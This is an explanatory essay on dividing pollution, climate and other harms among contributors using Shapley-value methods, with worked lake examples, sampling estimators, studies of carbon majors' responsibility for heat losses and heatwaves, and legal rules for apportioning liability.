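Measuring the wrong quantity is the easiest error to fix. Suppose C's pollutant is twice as toxic per unit as the others', and the harm depends only on total toxicity. The toxic amounts are then 1, 2 and 6, and the 36 tonnes divide into 4, 8 and 24. The Aumann-Shapley value gives these shares directly, because each added unit of C's pollutant increases the harm twice as much as a unit of the others'.

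In other cases, no conversion will help. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Accelerated Shapley Value for Fair Allocation in Power Systems*, divide a power grid's carbon emissions among its generators and consumers. Wind and solar generators get shares of zero or less because their power replaces power from fuel. Dividing the emissions in proportion to the electricity each generator supplies would give them positive shares, even though they helped to reduce emissions.

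An act's effect can also depend on which other acts occur. Suppose A releases 1 unit of ammonia, C releases 3 units of another gas, B releases nothing, and the harm comes entirely from the reaction between the two gases. If the harm in tonnes is 12 times the product of the two amounts, it is 36 tonnes. The Aumann-Shapley shares are 18 tonnes each for A and C, while dividing the harm by weight gives A 9 and C 27. A unit of ammonia would do no harm in clean air, so there is no fixed harm per unit for comparing it with the other gas.

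Timing matters when the harm doesn't depend only on the total amount. In the smooth case, suppose the lake flushes itself clean overnight, A and C release their units on Monday, and B releases its 2 on Tuesday. The lake loses 16 tonnes on Monday and 4 on Tuesday. Dividing all 20 tonnes in proportion to units released gives B 6.7, but B caused only Tuesday's 4. Feng and colleagues find a similar effect on the power grid, where a consumer can reduce its share by using the same total energy at different hours.

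If the pollutant stays in the lake, it is harder to decide whether the order of release should affect the shares. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that a few axioms allow only one way to divide the harm along a given path from zero to the actual amounts, so the division depends on which path you choose. If the path follows history at the smooth lake, with A releasing first, then B, then C, the shares are 1, 8 and 27 tonnes. C's share is larger per unit because the lake was already dirty when C released. Scaling the releases up together spreads that extra damage over all 6 units, which is easier to defend if every unit still in the water does the same harm, no matter who released first.

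## Estimating shares when the combinations are too many to test

Unlike proportional shares, Shapley values require working out the harm v of every set of acts. With n acts there are 2ⁿ sets.

With three causes, every combination can be tested even if the model is slow. *AutoCF* (Radfar, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides the flooding around Houston during Hurricane Harvey in 2017 among the sea, the rain and the rivers. A simulation of the real flood took 10 to 50 minutes, depending on the computer, and seven more runs covered the other combinations of causes. The eight results gave exact Shapley values for the flooded area, the number of buildings affected and other measures. Rain dominated the effects on buildings and people, while the sea mattered more for deep and long-lasting floods. With twenty causes, the same method would take about 20 years at 10 minutes a run.

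Some harm functions allow a shortcut. In the smooth case at the lake, where the harm is the square of the total release, an emitter's Shapley value is its own release times the total, however many emitters there are. But Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021) note in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* that exact calculation is NP-hard in general, so a method that was fast for every harm function would also give fast methods for a huge class of other problems for which nobody has found any.

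### Sampling the orders

Because the Shapley value is an average, you can estimate it from a random sample:

1. Put the acts in a random order.
2. Start with no acts, add them in that order, and work out the harm after each addition.
3. Assign each act the harm that it added.
4. Repeat with new random orders, and average each act's figures.

Adding n acts one at a time in a random order takes n + 1 evaluations of v and gives one estimate of each act's share. With 20 acts, sampling 1,000 orders takes 21,000 evaluations, while testing every combination takes about a million. The estimated shares add up to the whole harm however few orders you sample. Mann and Shapley used random sampling in 1960 to study voting in the US Electoral College, and *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) credits Castro and colleagues with extending it to cooperative games in general in 2009.

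The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many orders. For C's share of 24 tonnes in the low-threshold case, an estimate from 100 random orders would typically be off by about 1.7 tonnes, and one from 10,000 orders by about 0.17.

The bound that Castro and colleagues gave on this error holds only as the number of orders goes to infinity. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, give one that holds for any finite number. Let r be the gap between the most and the least harm that an act can add. The estimate is within ε of the true share, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of orders is at least

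ln(2/δ) × r² / (2ε²)

C adds either all 36 tonnes or nothing, so r is 36 tonnes, and 2,391 orders are enough to estimate C's share to within 1 tonne with 95 percent probability. The formula doesn't include the number of acts, so 2,391 orders would also be enough for any one of 3,000 emitters that together killed the same 36 tonnes. But their average share would be 0.012 tonnes, so an error of 1 tonne would make the estimate useless.

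Estimating the shares of small acts therefore takes far more orders. Suppose a million acts of similar size together cause an all-or-nothing harm. Each act triggers the harm in about one order in a million. To estimate one act's share to within about 10 percent, you need to see it trigger the harm about 100 times, which takes about 100 million orders. If you evaluate the harm after every addition, that makes 10¹⁴ evaluations. If the acts are exactly alike, you don't need to sample orders, because symmetry makes their shares equal.

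Choosing the orders carefully also reduces the error. Mitchell and colleagues found that orders spread evenly over all the possibilities gave a smaller error than random ones for the same number of evaluations. A simpler method is to follow each order with its reverse. In the smooth case, the order A, B, C assigns the emitters 1, 8 and 27 tonnes, and the reverse assigns them 11, 16 and 9. The averages are 6, 12 and 18, which are the exact Shapley values. Two orders are enough here because the emitters interact only two at a time, and each emitter comes once before and once after each of the others. In the low-threshold case, where there is also an interaction among all three emitters, the same two orders give 0, 18 and 18 instead of the exact values of 6, 6 and 24.

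### Replacing a slow model with a fast one

Sampling reduces the number of evaluations, but those that remain may still take a long time. Feng and colleagues had this problem when dividing the emissions of power grids. For each set of generators and consumers, they had to calculate which power plants would run to minimize total cost without overloading the lines. One calculation is quick, but their largest grid needed 100 million.

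They trained a neural network to predict the result instead. For each grid, they solved 10 million cases with varied prices, weather, demand and sets of participants, and used 7 million of them for training. Then they drew random sets of participants and used the network to predict each set's emissions. The estimated shares sum to the grid's actual total and, when added up over the members of each set, come as close as possible to these predictions. The table gives the time needed to divide one hour's emissions.

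| Grid | Generators and consumers | Exact calculation | Sampling with the full model | Sampling with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-bus test grid | 26 | 2 days | 12 hours | 5 seconds |
| 39-bus test grid | 31 | 70 days | 13 hours | 5 seconds |
| South Carolina | 290 | 10⁸³ minutes (estimate) | 5 days | 16 seconds |
| Texas | 1,951 | 10⁵⁸⁰ minutes (estimate) | 70 days | 3 minutes |

These times exclude solving the training cases, which took a computing cluster. Over a simulated year in Texas, consumers' share of the emissions was 165 percent, wind and solar's was −64 percent, coal plants' was 14 percent and gas plants' was −15 percent. The gas plants' share is probably negative because they often replace coal.

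On the smallest grid, Feng and colleagues could compare the estimates with exact values. For a single hour, sampling with the full model was off by 0.15 percent and sampling with the network by 0.64 percent. Over two weeks, the network's error fell to 0.17 percent because its errors in different hours partly cancelled out.

A stand-in therefore adds its own error. In *Shapley Context Pruning*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) use Shapley values to rank the sentences of a text by how much they help to answer a question. They prove that if the stand-in is wrong by at most ε for every set, the error in a share is, with high probability, at most a sampling term plus 2ε. The sampling term shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of orders sampled, but 2ε stays the same. The ε is doubled because an act's added harm is the difference between two values of v, and the stand-in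 may make one too high and the other too low.

The same holds for any mistake in v. Suppose the fish really die at 5 units, but the threshold in the model is 3. Sampling more orders will bring A's estimated share closer to 6 tonnes, though its true share is 0.

### Tracing a crash to single actions

*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) uses sampled Shapley values to explain disasters in simulated societies of language models. In an economy, 10 agents decide at each step whether to work and how much to consume. In a market, 10 agents buy, sell or hold 10 share indices. On a social network, 20 agents post and react to each other's posts, and formulas update their beliefs.

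Each society has a risk score. In the economy and the market, the score measures how erratic inflation or share prices have recently been. At each step, the new score is 94 percent of the old one plus 6 percent of the square of the change in inflation, or in the market's return, since the previous step. On the network, the score is the variance of the agents' beliefs, a measure of polarisation. An extreme event occurs when the score passes a threshold that experts have set.

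The list of contributing acts contains every action by every agent up to the event. An average run has about 340 actions in the economy, 270 in the market and 410 on the network. Even 270 actions can be combined into more than 10⁸¹ sets.

To find v(S), Tang and colleagues rerun the society from the start, keeping the actions in S as recorded and replacing each of the others with a safe action chosen by experts. The safe action is to work and consume at a fixed rate of 80 percent in the economy, to hold in the market, and to do nothing on the network. Prices and beliefs then develop by the simulator's usual rules. v(S) is the final risk score minus the score from a run in which every action is safe. The agents don't reconsider their actions during a rerun. If S includes a sale that an agent made because the price was falling, the agent still sells even when the price has not fallen.

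Tang and colleagues sampled 1,000 orders for each event, which takes roughly 340,000 reruns in the economy. To check the accuracy, they ran smaller versions of the economy and the market with 4 agents and 5 steps. Those 20 actions form about a million sets, few enough to calculate the shares exactly. They compared the sampled and exact shares by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. With 10 orders, the average similarity ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, depending on the society and the language model. With 1,000 orders, it was above 0.99 for both societies and all five language models.

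A similarity of 0.99 corresponds to an error of at least 14 percent, compared with 0.15 percent for Feng and colleagues' sampling on the same measure. The check covered only 20 actions, whereas the main runs had hundreds.

To see when the risk built up, Tang and colleagues added up the shares step by step until the total reached 90 percent of the threshold. In the economy, this happened after 21 to 54 percent of the run on average, depending on the language model, so actions taken long before the event accounted for most of the risk. In the market, it took 78 to 98 percent of the run, and on the network at least 98 percent. The averages come from five runs per language model, and the runs in the economy varied widely.

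Tang and colleagues also conclude that a small subset of agents typically drives an extreme event, but the Gini coefficients they give as evidence are too low to show this. The coefficient is 0 if all the agents' contributions are equal and close to 1 if one agent accounts for nearly everything. It was 0.46 to 0.61 in the economy, 0.43 to 0.51 in the market and 0.33 to 0.40 on the network. The market's coefficient would be 0.5 if five of its ten agents split the risk equally and the other five had none. Tang and colleagues also ignore the signs of the contributions, so an agent that lowered the risk counts like one that raised it. Twenty random numbers from a bell curve around zero, with their signs ignored, have a coefficient of about 0.4, so the network's figures are no higher than chance would produce.

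As a further test, they replaced the 10 actions with the highest shares with safe ones. This lowered the risk by 51 to 78 percent in the market and by 9 to 40 percent on the network. Replacing 10 random actions in the market lowered it by at most 8 percent. The economy was less predictable. With the language model Qwen-Plus, replacing the top 3 actions raised the risk by 32 percent, and replacing 3 random actions raised it by 86 percent. Apparently, a supposedly safe action can disturb an economy when everyone else's actions stay as recorded.

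### What more computing cannot fix

Sampling 100,000 orders instead of 1,000 gives more precise estimates of the shares, but it can't reveal a mistake in v, because v depends on the simulator and the safe actions, not on the sample. Replacing the top actions can't reveal one either, because the reruns use the same simulator and safe actions.

Simulated societies can be very sensitive to details that their designers consider trivial. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Changing only the layout of the text describing a player's character, for example from prose to a table, shifted the rate of cooperation by up to 76 percentage points in one model and by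 1 point in another. In a simulated social network, changing who was connected to whom shifted the measures of polarisation. Ye and colleagues argue that claims about policy need the strictest checks for such effects.

Language models also tend to simulate similar, average people, according to *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025). Such simulations could understate how much harm a few unusual people cause. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites critical reviews that find simulations with language models harder to understand, replicate and ground in data than older simulations with hand-written rules.

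The shares also depend on the number of agents. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems*, a later paper from the same laboratory, finds that small panels of Bluesky users distort the shares even more when the outcome is the variance in reach and activity than when it is a topic's heat. The 1 percent of users with the most followers had a share of about 10 percent overall, but 71 to 80 percent in panels of highly visible users. The paper uses a formula for the outcome instead of reruns, and it doesn't present its shares as claims about what would have happened without a particular user.

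Real institutions would have to build v without a simulator whose rules they know. A stock exchange can record every order, as the simulated market does, but nobody can rerun last year's trading with one order changed. The exchange would need a model of how prices respond to orders, and the model's errors would carry over into the shares.

Choosing the safe actions would be just as hard. In the simulated market's comparison world, nobody trades, and no exchange could operate like that. If the safe action were instead to sell a normal amount, a trader who sold that amount would have a share of zero, like an emitter that keeps to its permit. A hospital deciding whom to treat first has no equivalent of holding, because waiting may be the most dangerous choice.

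An institution could repeat the calculation with several safe actions and several versions of its model. If the same trader has the largest share every time, that result doesn't depend on those choices. If the trader's share ranges from 5 to 40 percent, the institution should report that range, even if the sampling error of each figure is small.

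## How climate attribution science assigns shares to emitters

Climate scientists already build harm functions for a real harm. They can't rerun the twentieth century without an oil company, just as an exchange can't rerun last year's trading, but they understand how carbon dioxide warms the planet far better than anyone understands how traders respond to prices. In the field of climate attribution, they estimate how much human emissions have changed the weather. In the last few years, researchers have extended this work to single companies and to the money people lost.

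### From barrels to lost income

Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, estimate how much income the world lost to extreme heat between 1991 and 2020 because of 111 carbon majors, which are large fossil fuel producers. They take each company's emissions from a public database, which is compiled by multiplying the oil, gas and coal in company records by standard emission figures for each fuel. They count scope 1 and scope 3 emissions, so the emissions from oil that Chevron sold count as Chevron's even though a motorist burned it. This method attributes 16.6 billion tonnes of carbon to Saudi Aramco from 1920 to 2020, 14.2 billion to Chevron and 13.2 billion to ExxonMobil.

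To get from emissions to warming, researchers have used FaIR, a simple climate model that calculates a single temperature for the whole planet. They run it from 1750 to 2020 with all human emissions, then again without one company's emissions. The difference in warming is the company's leave-one-out contribution. For Chevron, it is about 0.025°C in 2020, when total warming was just over 1°C. Nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, so they repeat each run with 1,001 sets of parameters. With all emissions included, the runs average 1.05°C of warming for 2010–2019, close to the UN climate panel's estimate of 1.07°C for human-made warming.

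The next step, called pattern scaling, converts global warming into local heat. Callahan and Mankin used 80 simulations from detailed climate models to calculate how much the five hottest days of the year warm in each state or province per degree of global warming. They then multiplied that ratio by the company's contribution to global warming. If the hottest days in a province warm by 1.5°C per degree, for example, Chevron's contribution of 0.025°C makes them about 0.04°C hotter.

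The last step estimates the income lost to the heat with a damage function, an equation that links temperature to income. Callahan and Mankin estimated theirs from regional records of temperature and economic growth for 1979 to 2016. In the tropics, an extra 1°C on the five hottest days cuts growth in income per person by more than 1 percentage point. In temperate regions the effect is modest, and where the annual average temperature is below about 14°C, it is negligible or even positive. Growth speeds up again over the next two or three years, as farmers replant and people return to work, so the equation treats all losses as temporary.

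Emissions also raise each region's average temperature, and an extra degree on the hottest days does more damage in a warmer region. The effects of higher average temperatures and hotter extremes interact, so the harm is not exactly additive.

Callahan and Mankin then calculate each region's income with and without the company's emissions. They do this 10,000 times, drawing different values for the uncertain parts of the chain each time. The table gives the average losses over 1991–2020, in trillions of 2020 US dollars.

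| Emissions removed | Loss | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco | 2.05 | 0.85–3.64 |
| Gazprom | 2.00 | 0.83–3.55 |
| Chevron | 1.98 | 0.79–3.57 |
| ExxonMobil | 1.91 | 0.77–3.43 |
| BP | 1.45 | 0.59–2.60 |
| All five together | 9 | |
| All 111 companies together | 28 | 12–49 |

### Do the companies' losses add up?

The five separate losses sum to 9.39 trillion dollars, while the joint loss is 9 trillion. Callahan and Mankin round the joint loss to the nearest trillion, so it could be anywhere from 8.5 to 9.5 trillion. The sum of the separate losses is therefore at most about 10 percent too high, and may not be too high at all. In the smooth lake example, where the harm is the square of the total release, the sum of the leave-one-out contributions was 61 percent too high.

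This is a weak test of additivity because the five companies' share of emissions is small. Callahan and Mankin also ran the model with made-up emitters responsible for different percentages of all emissions since 1850. The loss rose almost in a straight line, by 834 billion dollars for each percentage point, which implies that the five companies account for only about a tenth of emissions. If the loss had instead risen with the square of emissions, as at the smooth lake, removing each company's emissions separately and adding up the losses would have overstated the joint loss by only about 5 percent, which rounding could easily hide.

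Larger groups give a sharper test. Removing all the investor-owned companies reduces the estimated loss by 14 trillion dollars, removing all the state-owned ones also reduces it by 14 trillion, and removing both reduces it by 28 trillion. With a squared relationship, removing both groups, which together account for roughly a third of emissions, would have reduced the loss by about 25 trillion. Global heat losses are therefore close to additive, and proportional shares should be a good approximation.

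Tonnes are still an imperfect guide to the loss attributed to a company, because the date of an emission matters. Saudi Aramco's total since 1920 is 17 percent higher than Chevron's, but the loss attributed to it is only 4 percent higher. Much of Saudi Aramco's oil is recent, and carbon dioxide emitted in 2015 can't have worsened a heatwave in 1995. Methane may also explain some of the gap, because the loss figures include it and the carbon dioxide totals don't.

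### One heatwave at a time

People harmed by a particular heatwave need an estimate of a company's share of the loss from that event, not from thirty years of heat. Callahan and Mankin also calculate shares for single events, by removing a company's effect only in the year of the event. Chevron's part of the loss is 1.9 billion dollars for the 1998 heatwave in India, 3 billion for France in 2003, 2.8 billion for Russia in 2010 and 28.8 billion for the United States in 2012. The uncertainty is larger for a single event. For Russia, the 90 percent range runs from a gain of 1 billion dollars to a loss of 7.7 billion.

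Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, estimate how much hotter and more likely each heatwave became, rather than its financial cost. They started with the 226 heatwaves that an international disaster database lists for 2000 to 2023 and kept 213 after statistical checks. The list is geographically uneven, with only nine of the 226 in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean.

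For each heatwave, the researchers calculated the average temperature in the affected region over the same dates in every year since 1950, and fitted a probability curve to these temperatures. They assumed that global warming shifts the whole curve towards hotter temperatures, in proportion to the warming, without changing its shape. They then compared today's curve with the one for 1850–1900 to estimate how much hotter and more likely the heatwave had become. They repeated this with a second temperature record and with climate models. For example, climate change made the 2021 heatwave in the northwestern United States 3.1°C hotter and more than 10,000 times as likely. The probability estimate is very uncertain, since the lower end of its 95 percent confidence interval is only seven times.

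Quilcaille and colleagues then ran another simple climate model, OSCAR, leaving out the emissions of 180 carbon majors one at a time. Their list includes cement producers and whole states, such as the former Soviet Union. Of the 1.30°C of warming by 2023, they attribute 0.67°C to the 180 together, and half of that to the 14 largest.

The extra heat is easy to divide because the curve shifts in proportion to global warming, so an emitter responsible for 2 percent of the warming is responsible for 2 percent of the extra heat. The median heatwave of 2010–2019 was 1.68°C hotter because of climate change. The 14 largest carbon majors added 0.47°C of this and the other 166 added 0.38°C, together about half. No single carbon major added more than 0.18°C to any of the heatwaves.

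### Dividing a probability

The probability of a heatwave rises faster the warmer the climate already is, so emitters' separately calculated contributions do not sum to the total increase. Suppose the probability doubles with every 0.1°C of global warming, and six equal emitters add 0.1°C each. Without them the yearly chance of the heatwave is 0.156 percent, and with all six it is 10 percent. Removing one emitter halves the chance, so its leave-one-out contribution is 5 percentage points. Adding one emitter to a world without the other five raises the chance by 0.156 points, which is its add-one-in contribution. The six leave-one-out contributions sum to 30 points and the six add-one-in contributions to 0.9, but the total increase is 9.8.

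Quilcaille and colleagues calculate both contributions and take the average. This equals the Shapley value if emitters interact only in pairs, as at the smooth lake. If three or more emitters interact, the averages may not add up to the total harm. In the low-threshold case, where 3 units kill all the fish, the averages are 0, 0 and 18 tonnes, which add up to half of the loss. With the six emitters above, the averages add up to 15.5 points, more than 1.5 times the real increase.

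To check the method, Quilcaille and colleagues added up the contributions to each heatwave, including the part due to other causes, and compared the sum with the total probability. The check failed for one event, a 2022 heatwave in Cyprus, which they dropped. For the other 213, the average came closer to the total than either leave-one-out or add-one-in. That supports the average over the alternatives they tried, but the confidence intervals for such rare events can be so wide that passing the check doesn't prove much.

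The Aumann-Shapley value, which scales all emitters up together, would be a simpler way to divide the increase in probability. Because the probability in the statistical model depends only on total warming, each emitter's share would be proportional to its warming. The shares would automatically sum to the whole increase. In the example with six emitters, each would get a sixth of 9.8 points, or about 1.6 points.

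### Heatwaves that many emitters "made possible"

The best-known finding of Quilcaille and colleagues is that each carbon major's emissions were enough to make some heatwaves possible, from 16 for Elgaugol, the smallest emitter, to 53 for the former Soviet Union, the largest. They count a heatwave as made possible if the emissions made it at least 10,000 times as likely as in 1850–1900.

These counts add up to at least 2,880 heatwaves across all 180 carbon majors, but the study covers only 213 heatwaves. By its median estimates, climate change as a whole made only 55 of them 10,000 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 7 to 158.

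The counts are so high because of the way the ratio is defined. For emitter e it is

1 + P_e / P_0

P_e is the probability that the emitter adds, averaged as described above, and P_0 is the probability in the climate of 1850–1900. Suppose a heatwave had a yearly chance of one in a billion then and has a chance of one in 100 now. An emitter that adds one in 100,000 to the chance has a ratio of about 10,000, although it accounts for only a thousandth of the present chance. A thousand such emitters could each have "made possible" the same heatwave. Their added probabilities can be summed, since a thousand times one in 100,000 is one in 100. The number of emitters whose ratio passes 10,000 does not show how to divide responsibility for the heatwave between them. Similarly, in the threshold case at the lake, B and C could each have saved all 36 tonnes of fish.

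Quilcaille and colleagues also write that the "sole emissions" of these companies would have made the heatwaves possible. I don't think their formula shows this. P_e is the increase in a heatwave's probability when a company's emissions are added to a climate that others have already warmed, whereas P_0 is the heatwave's probability in a climate that nobody had warmed much. The 166 smaller carbon majors each added about 0.002°C to the median heatwave of the 2010s. If one of them had been the only emitter in history, a heatwave that was virtually impossible in 1850–1900 would still have been virtually impossible in the 2010s.

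*Assigning historical responsibilities for extreme weather events* (Otto, Skeie and colleagues, 2017) estimated how much the emissions of different countries had raised the risk of a single heatwave. Inside Climate News' *How Responsible Is Each Country When an Extreme Climate Event Strikes?* gives the increases as 37 percent for the EU, 34 percent for the United States, 21 percent for China and 18 percent for India. The figures can add up to more than 100 percent (here, 110) because they are increases in the risk, not shares of it. To turn them into shares, you would also need the increase due to everyone else's emissions and a rule for handling interactions between emissions.

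### The Brazilian proposal

Diplomats discussed how to divide responsibility for warming among countries long before the question was applied to companies. In 1997, during the Kyoto Protocol negotiations, Brazil proposed that developed countries cut their emissions in proportion to their responsibility for the greenhouse effect. Miguez, in *Responsibility and Climate Change*, a presentation for Brazil's science ministry, complains that the negotiators never tried to find an objective criterion for how much to cut. The negotiators considered Brazil's proposal too complicated and referred it to scientific advisers.

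Ian Enting, an Australian mathematician who worked on it, had found errors in the original calculation, which exaggerated the United Kingdom's contribution about threefold. He had also noticed that warming isn't strictly proportional to emissions, so there are several ways to divide it. As Enting explains in *Automatic differentiation in the analysis of strategies for mitigation of global change*, an extra tonne of carbon dioxide traps less heat when there is already a lot in the air.

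In *Comparison of formalisms for attributing responsibility for climate change*, Trudinger and Enting (2005) compared seven rules and preferred two, the time-sliced method and the marginal method.

The time-sliced method assigns warming to emissions in the order they were released. You run a climate model with all emissions stopping in 1960, then with all emissions stopping in 1980, and so on. The extra warming in each run is attributed to emissions from the added years. Earlier emitters are assigned more warming per tonne, because each extra tonne of carbon dioxide causes less warming as the gas accumulates. This differs from the smooth lake, where dividing the loss in order of release gave later emitters more per unit.

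The marginal method estimates how much the warming would change if a country had emitted slightly more or less. Let S(t) be the extra warming in 2000 from one more tonne emitted in year t, and E(t) the country's emissions in that year. The country's contribution is the sum of E(t) × S(t) over all years. The curve S(t) is the same for every country, so once you have it, you can find any country's share over any period. S(t) falls towards zero in the last years before 2000 because the oceans warm slowly, and most of the warming from those years' emissions hadn't happened by 2000.

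Marginal contributions don't have to add up to the actual warming. At the smooth lake, an extra unit kills about 12 tonnes of fish when the total is 6 units, so the marginal contributions are 12, 24 and 36 tonnes, which add up to twice the loss. Enting also gives a version that rescales the contributions to match the actual total, which here brings them back to 6, 12 and 18 tonnes.

Trudinger and Enting found that the choice among seven rules for dividing warming typically changed a region's share by up to a few percent. The effect was largest for regions whose emissions history differed greatly from the average. The choice of rule produced a range of results about a fifth as wide as the range from other choices, such as which climate model to use and which gases to count. The rule is therefore one of the smaller sources of disagreement about regions' shares.

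An international group of more than 40 researchers continued the work and reported to the UN's climate body. Its report, UNFCCC's *Results of the work on scientific and methodological aspects of the proposal* (2008), puts the main shares of the warming in 2000 at about 40 percent for the countries that belonged to the OECD in 1990, and 24 percent for Asia. The table shows the effect of changing some of the assumptions.

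| Change in the calculation | Effect on shares |
|---|---|
| Count emissions from 1990 instead of 1890 | OECD down 6 points, Asia up 8 points |
| Count only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, leaving out land use and other gases | OECD up 21 points, Asia down 14 points |
| Use a different dataset for land use and forestry | Latin America down from 14 to 8 percent |

The last row is a question of fact that better data could settle. The other two depend on what the share is for, and the UNFCCC report found that such policy choices generally matter more than the scientific ones. Höhne and Blok (2005), in *Calculating historical contributions to climate change*, compared several climate indicators, including current emissions, cumulative emissions and the rise in temperature. According to the UNFCCC report, however, the choice of indicator makes a large difference, up to a factor of two, for only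 a few countries.

### When to start counting

Callahan and Mankin tried three starting years for an emitter responsible for 5 percent of global emissions, each time estimating losses for 1991–2020.

| Emissions counted from | Loss in trillions of dollars | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 4.2 | 1.7–7.5 |
| 1977 | 3.3 | 1.4–5.8 |
| 1990 | 2.5 | 1.05–4.47 |

One study uses 1990 as a start date because scientists were reaching a consensus on climate change around then. Starting in 1990 instead of 1850 lowers the loss by 40 percent. According to earlier research that the study cites, ExxonMobil made its first successful projection of global warming in 1977.

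The missing 1.7 trillion dollars of damage still happened. A later start treats the earlier emissions as background, like the poisonous mud at the lake when it is left off the list of contributing acts, so nobody is assigned responsibility for the damage they did. In the UN report, by contrast, countries' shares always sum to 100 percent of the warming being divided, so moving the start to 1990 shifts responsibility from countries that industrialised early to those that industrialised late.

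The reasons for choosing 1977 or 1990 concern what emitters knew, which affects blame. A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 1950 warms the planet whether or not anyone at the company understood the greenhouse effect. It would be clearer to calculate the causal share from the earliest reliable date and then decide separately how much of it to excuse, so that everybody can see how much was excused. Poor early records are a different reason to start later, because they affect the calculation of the causal share.

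### Objections and replies

The damage function is the weakest step in the calculation from emissions to money. The range for Chevron, 0.79 to 3.57 trillion dollars, is wide but still leaves out some uncertainty. Callahan and Mankin estimated the uncertainty in the damage function by refitting the same equation to resampled data, which can't show whether a different equation would be better. They also measured heat by the five hottest days partly because this had the clearest economic effect of the measures they compared, and that choice may bias the estimate upwards. For many poor, hot regions without income records, they had to predict incomes from national figures and satellite images of lights at night.

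Callahan and Mankin reply that other measures of heat gave broadly similar damage functions, and that anyone can replace theirs with another and rerun the calculation. They also note that their total covers only extreme heat, not floods, storms or rising seas.

The damage function matters less if you want a share instead of a sum of money. The loss attributed to Chevron is about 7 percent of the loss attributed to all 111 companies, whether you compare the central estimates, the lower ends of the ranges or the upper ends. If heat does more economic damage than Callahan and Mankin think, the losses attributed to Chevron and to the other companies all rise. Someone with a reliable figure for the companies' total damage could therefore use the 7 percent without relying on Callahan and Mankin's dollar figures.

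In July 2026 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a review of research attributing extreme weather to climate change. Their release, *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026), reports the highest confidence for extreme heat, extreme cold and large-scale heavy rain, and the lowest for small, short-lived events such as thunderstorms and tornadoes. It describes the attribution of deaths and economic losses as an emerging area. For heatwaves, these findings support the first steps of the chain more strongly than the last. They also suggest that a similar calculation for tornado damage would be much less reliable.

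The review makes no recommendation about how to use the science, according to Politico's *New climate report adds fuel to billion-dollar legal fight* (2026). The Independent Petroleum Association of America nevertheless accused climate activists and plaintiffs' lawyers of influencing it, but a complaint about motives alone doesn't show that any step of the calculation is wrong. The committee's chair, the atmospheric scientist James Hurrell, replied that its members had kept to their task and that the field grew out of a desire to understand climate change, not lawsuits.

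A more substantial objection is that the calculation ignores the enormous benefits of fossil fuels. Callahan and Mankin accept the scale of the benefits, but say that customers have already paid the companies for them, while nobody has paid for the damage. They compare the companies to a drug maker, which is liable for failing to warn patients about side effects even if its drug helps people. They also say the damage has fallen most heavily on the poorest people, who benefited least from the fuel. I find this convincing as a defence of the causal share, since a benefit to a driver in Texas doesn't reduce the heat in India. Whether benefits should reduce what a company pays is a separate question, which Callahan and Mankin leave to the courts.

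The comparison world also leaves out the oil that rivals would have sold in Chevron's place. Callahan and Mankin say that their comparison fits equally well with a world in which the company sold the same fuel but prevented or removed the emissions. That makes the calculation consistent, but it doesn't estimate what would have happened if Chevron had closed.

Burning fossil fuels also releases aerosols, tiny particles that cool the climate. Quilcaille and colleagues cite an estimate that aerosols reduce the fossil fuel sector's contribution to warming by about 10 percent. They didn't divide this cooling among the companies, because it is local and depends on where the fuel is burned and what filters are used. Counting it would lower the companies' shares for heat, but those shares also leave out the roughly 5 million deaths the particles cause each year.

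The last objection is that the emissions belong to the people who burn the fuel, not the companies that extract it. Quilcaille and colleagues reply that counting them for the producers is a modelling choice that fills a gap in the research and doesn't rule out other ways of allocating responsibility. The choice has large effects. The 33 carbon majors with headquarters in the United States account for 10 percent of all carbon dioxide emissions since 1850. The UN report, which counted emissions where they took place and included methane and nitrous oxide, attributed 20 percent of the warming in 2000 to the United States.

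## How courts divide liability

A judge or jury first decides which defendants caused the harm, and only then how much each pays. Defendants who didn't cause the harm pay nothing, no matter how careless they were.

For the first decision, courts usually ask the but-for question, which is whether the harm would still have happened if the defendant had been careful, not if the defendant had been absent. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) gives the example of a cricket ground whose wall is nine feet tall but should be ten. If a ball flies over at eleven feet and breaks a window, the owner isn't liable, because a ten-foot wall wouldn't have stopped it. The owner would be liable if courts compared what happened with a world without cricket.

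In another of their examples, two firms are each allowed to emit 10 units, but A emits 15 and B emits 25. The harm in money is the square of the total, 1,600. If A had kept to its limit, the harm would have been 1,225, so A's negligence added 375. If A had emitted nothing, the harm would have been 625, so A's activity added 975. If nobody can prove how much harm A would have avoided by keeping to its limit, a court might use the 975 instead. If that figure is unknown too, the court might treat A as a cause of the full 1,600. Lack of evidence can therefore more than quadruple A's liability.

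### Collecting the money

Under several liability, each defendant owes the victim only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole sum from any one defendant, who can then claim the others' shares from them. Suppose a court sets shares of 6, 12 and 18 tonnes for A, B and C, the three emitters at the lake, and C is bankrupt. With several liability, the fishermen recover 18 of their 36 tonnes. With joint and several liability, they can recover all 36 from A or B, and A and B have to cover C's share between them.

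French law divides liability among wrongdoers who were at fault according to the gravity of their faults and their causal roles, Bruno Deffains writes in his introduction to a 2022 reissue of Ferey and Dehez (2016), *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*. If nobody was at fault, only the causal roles count, and equal shares are the fallback.

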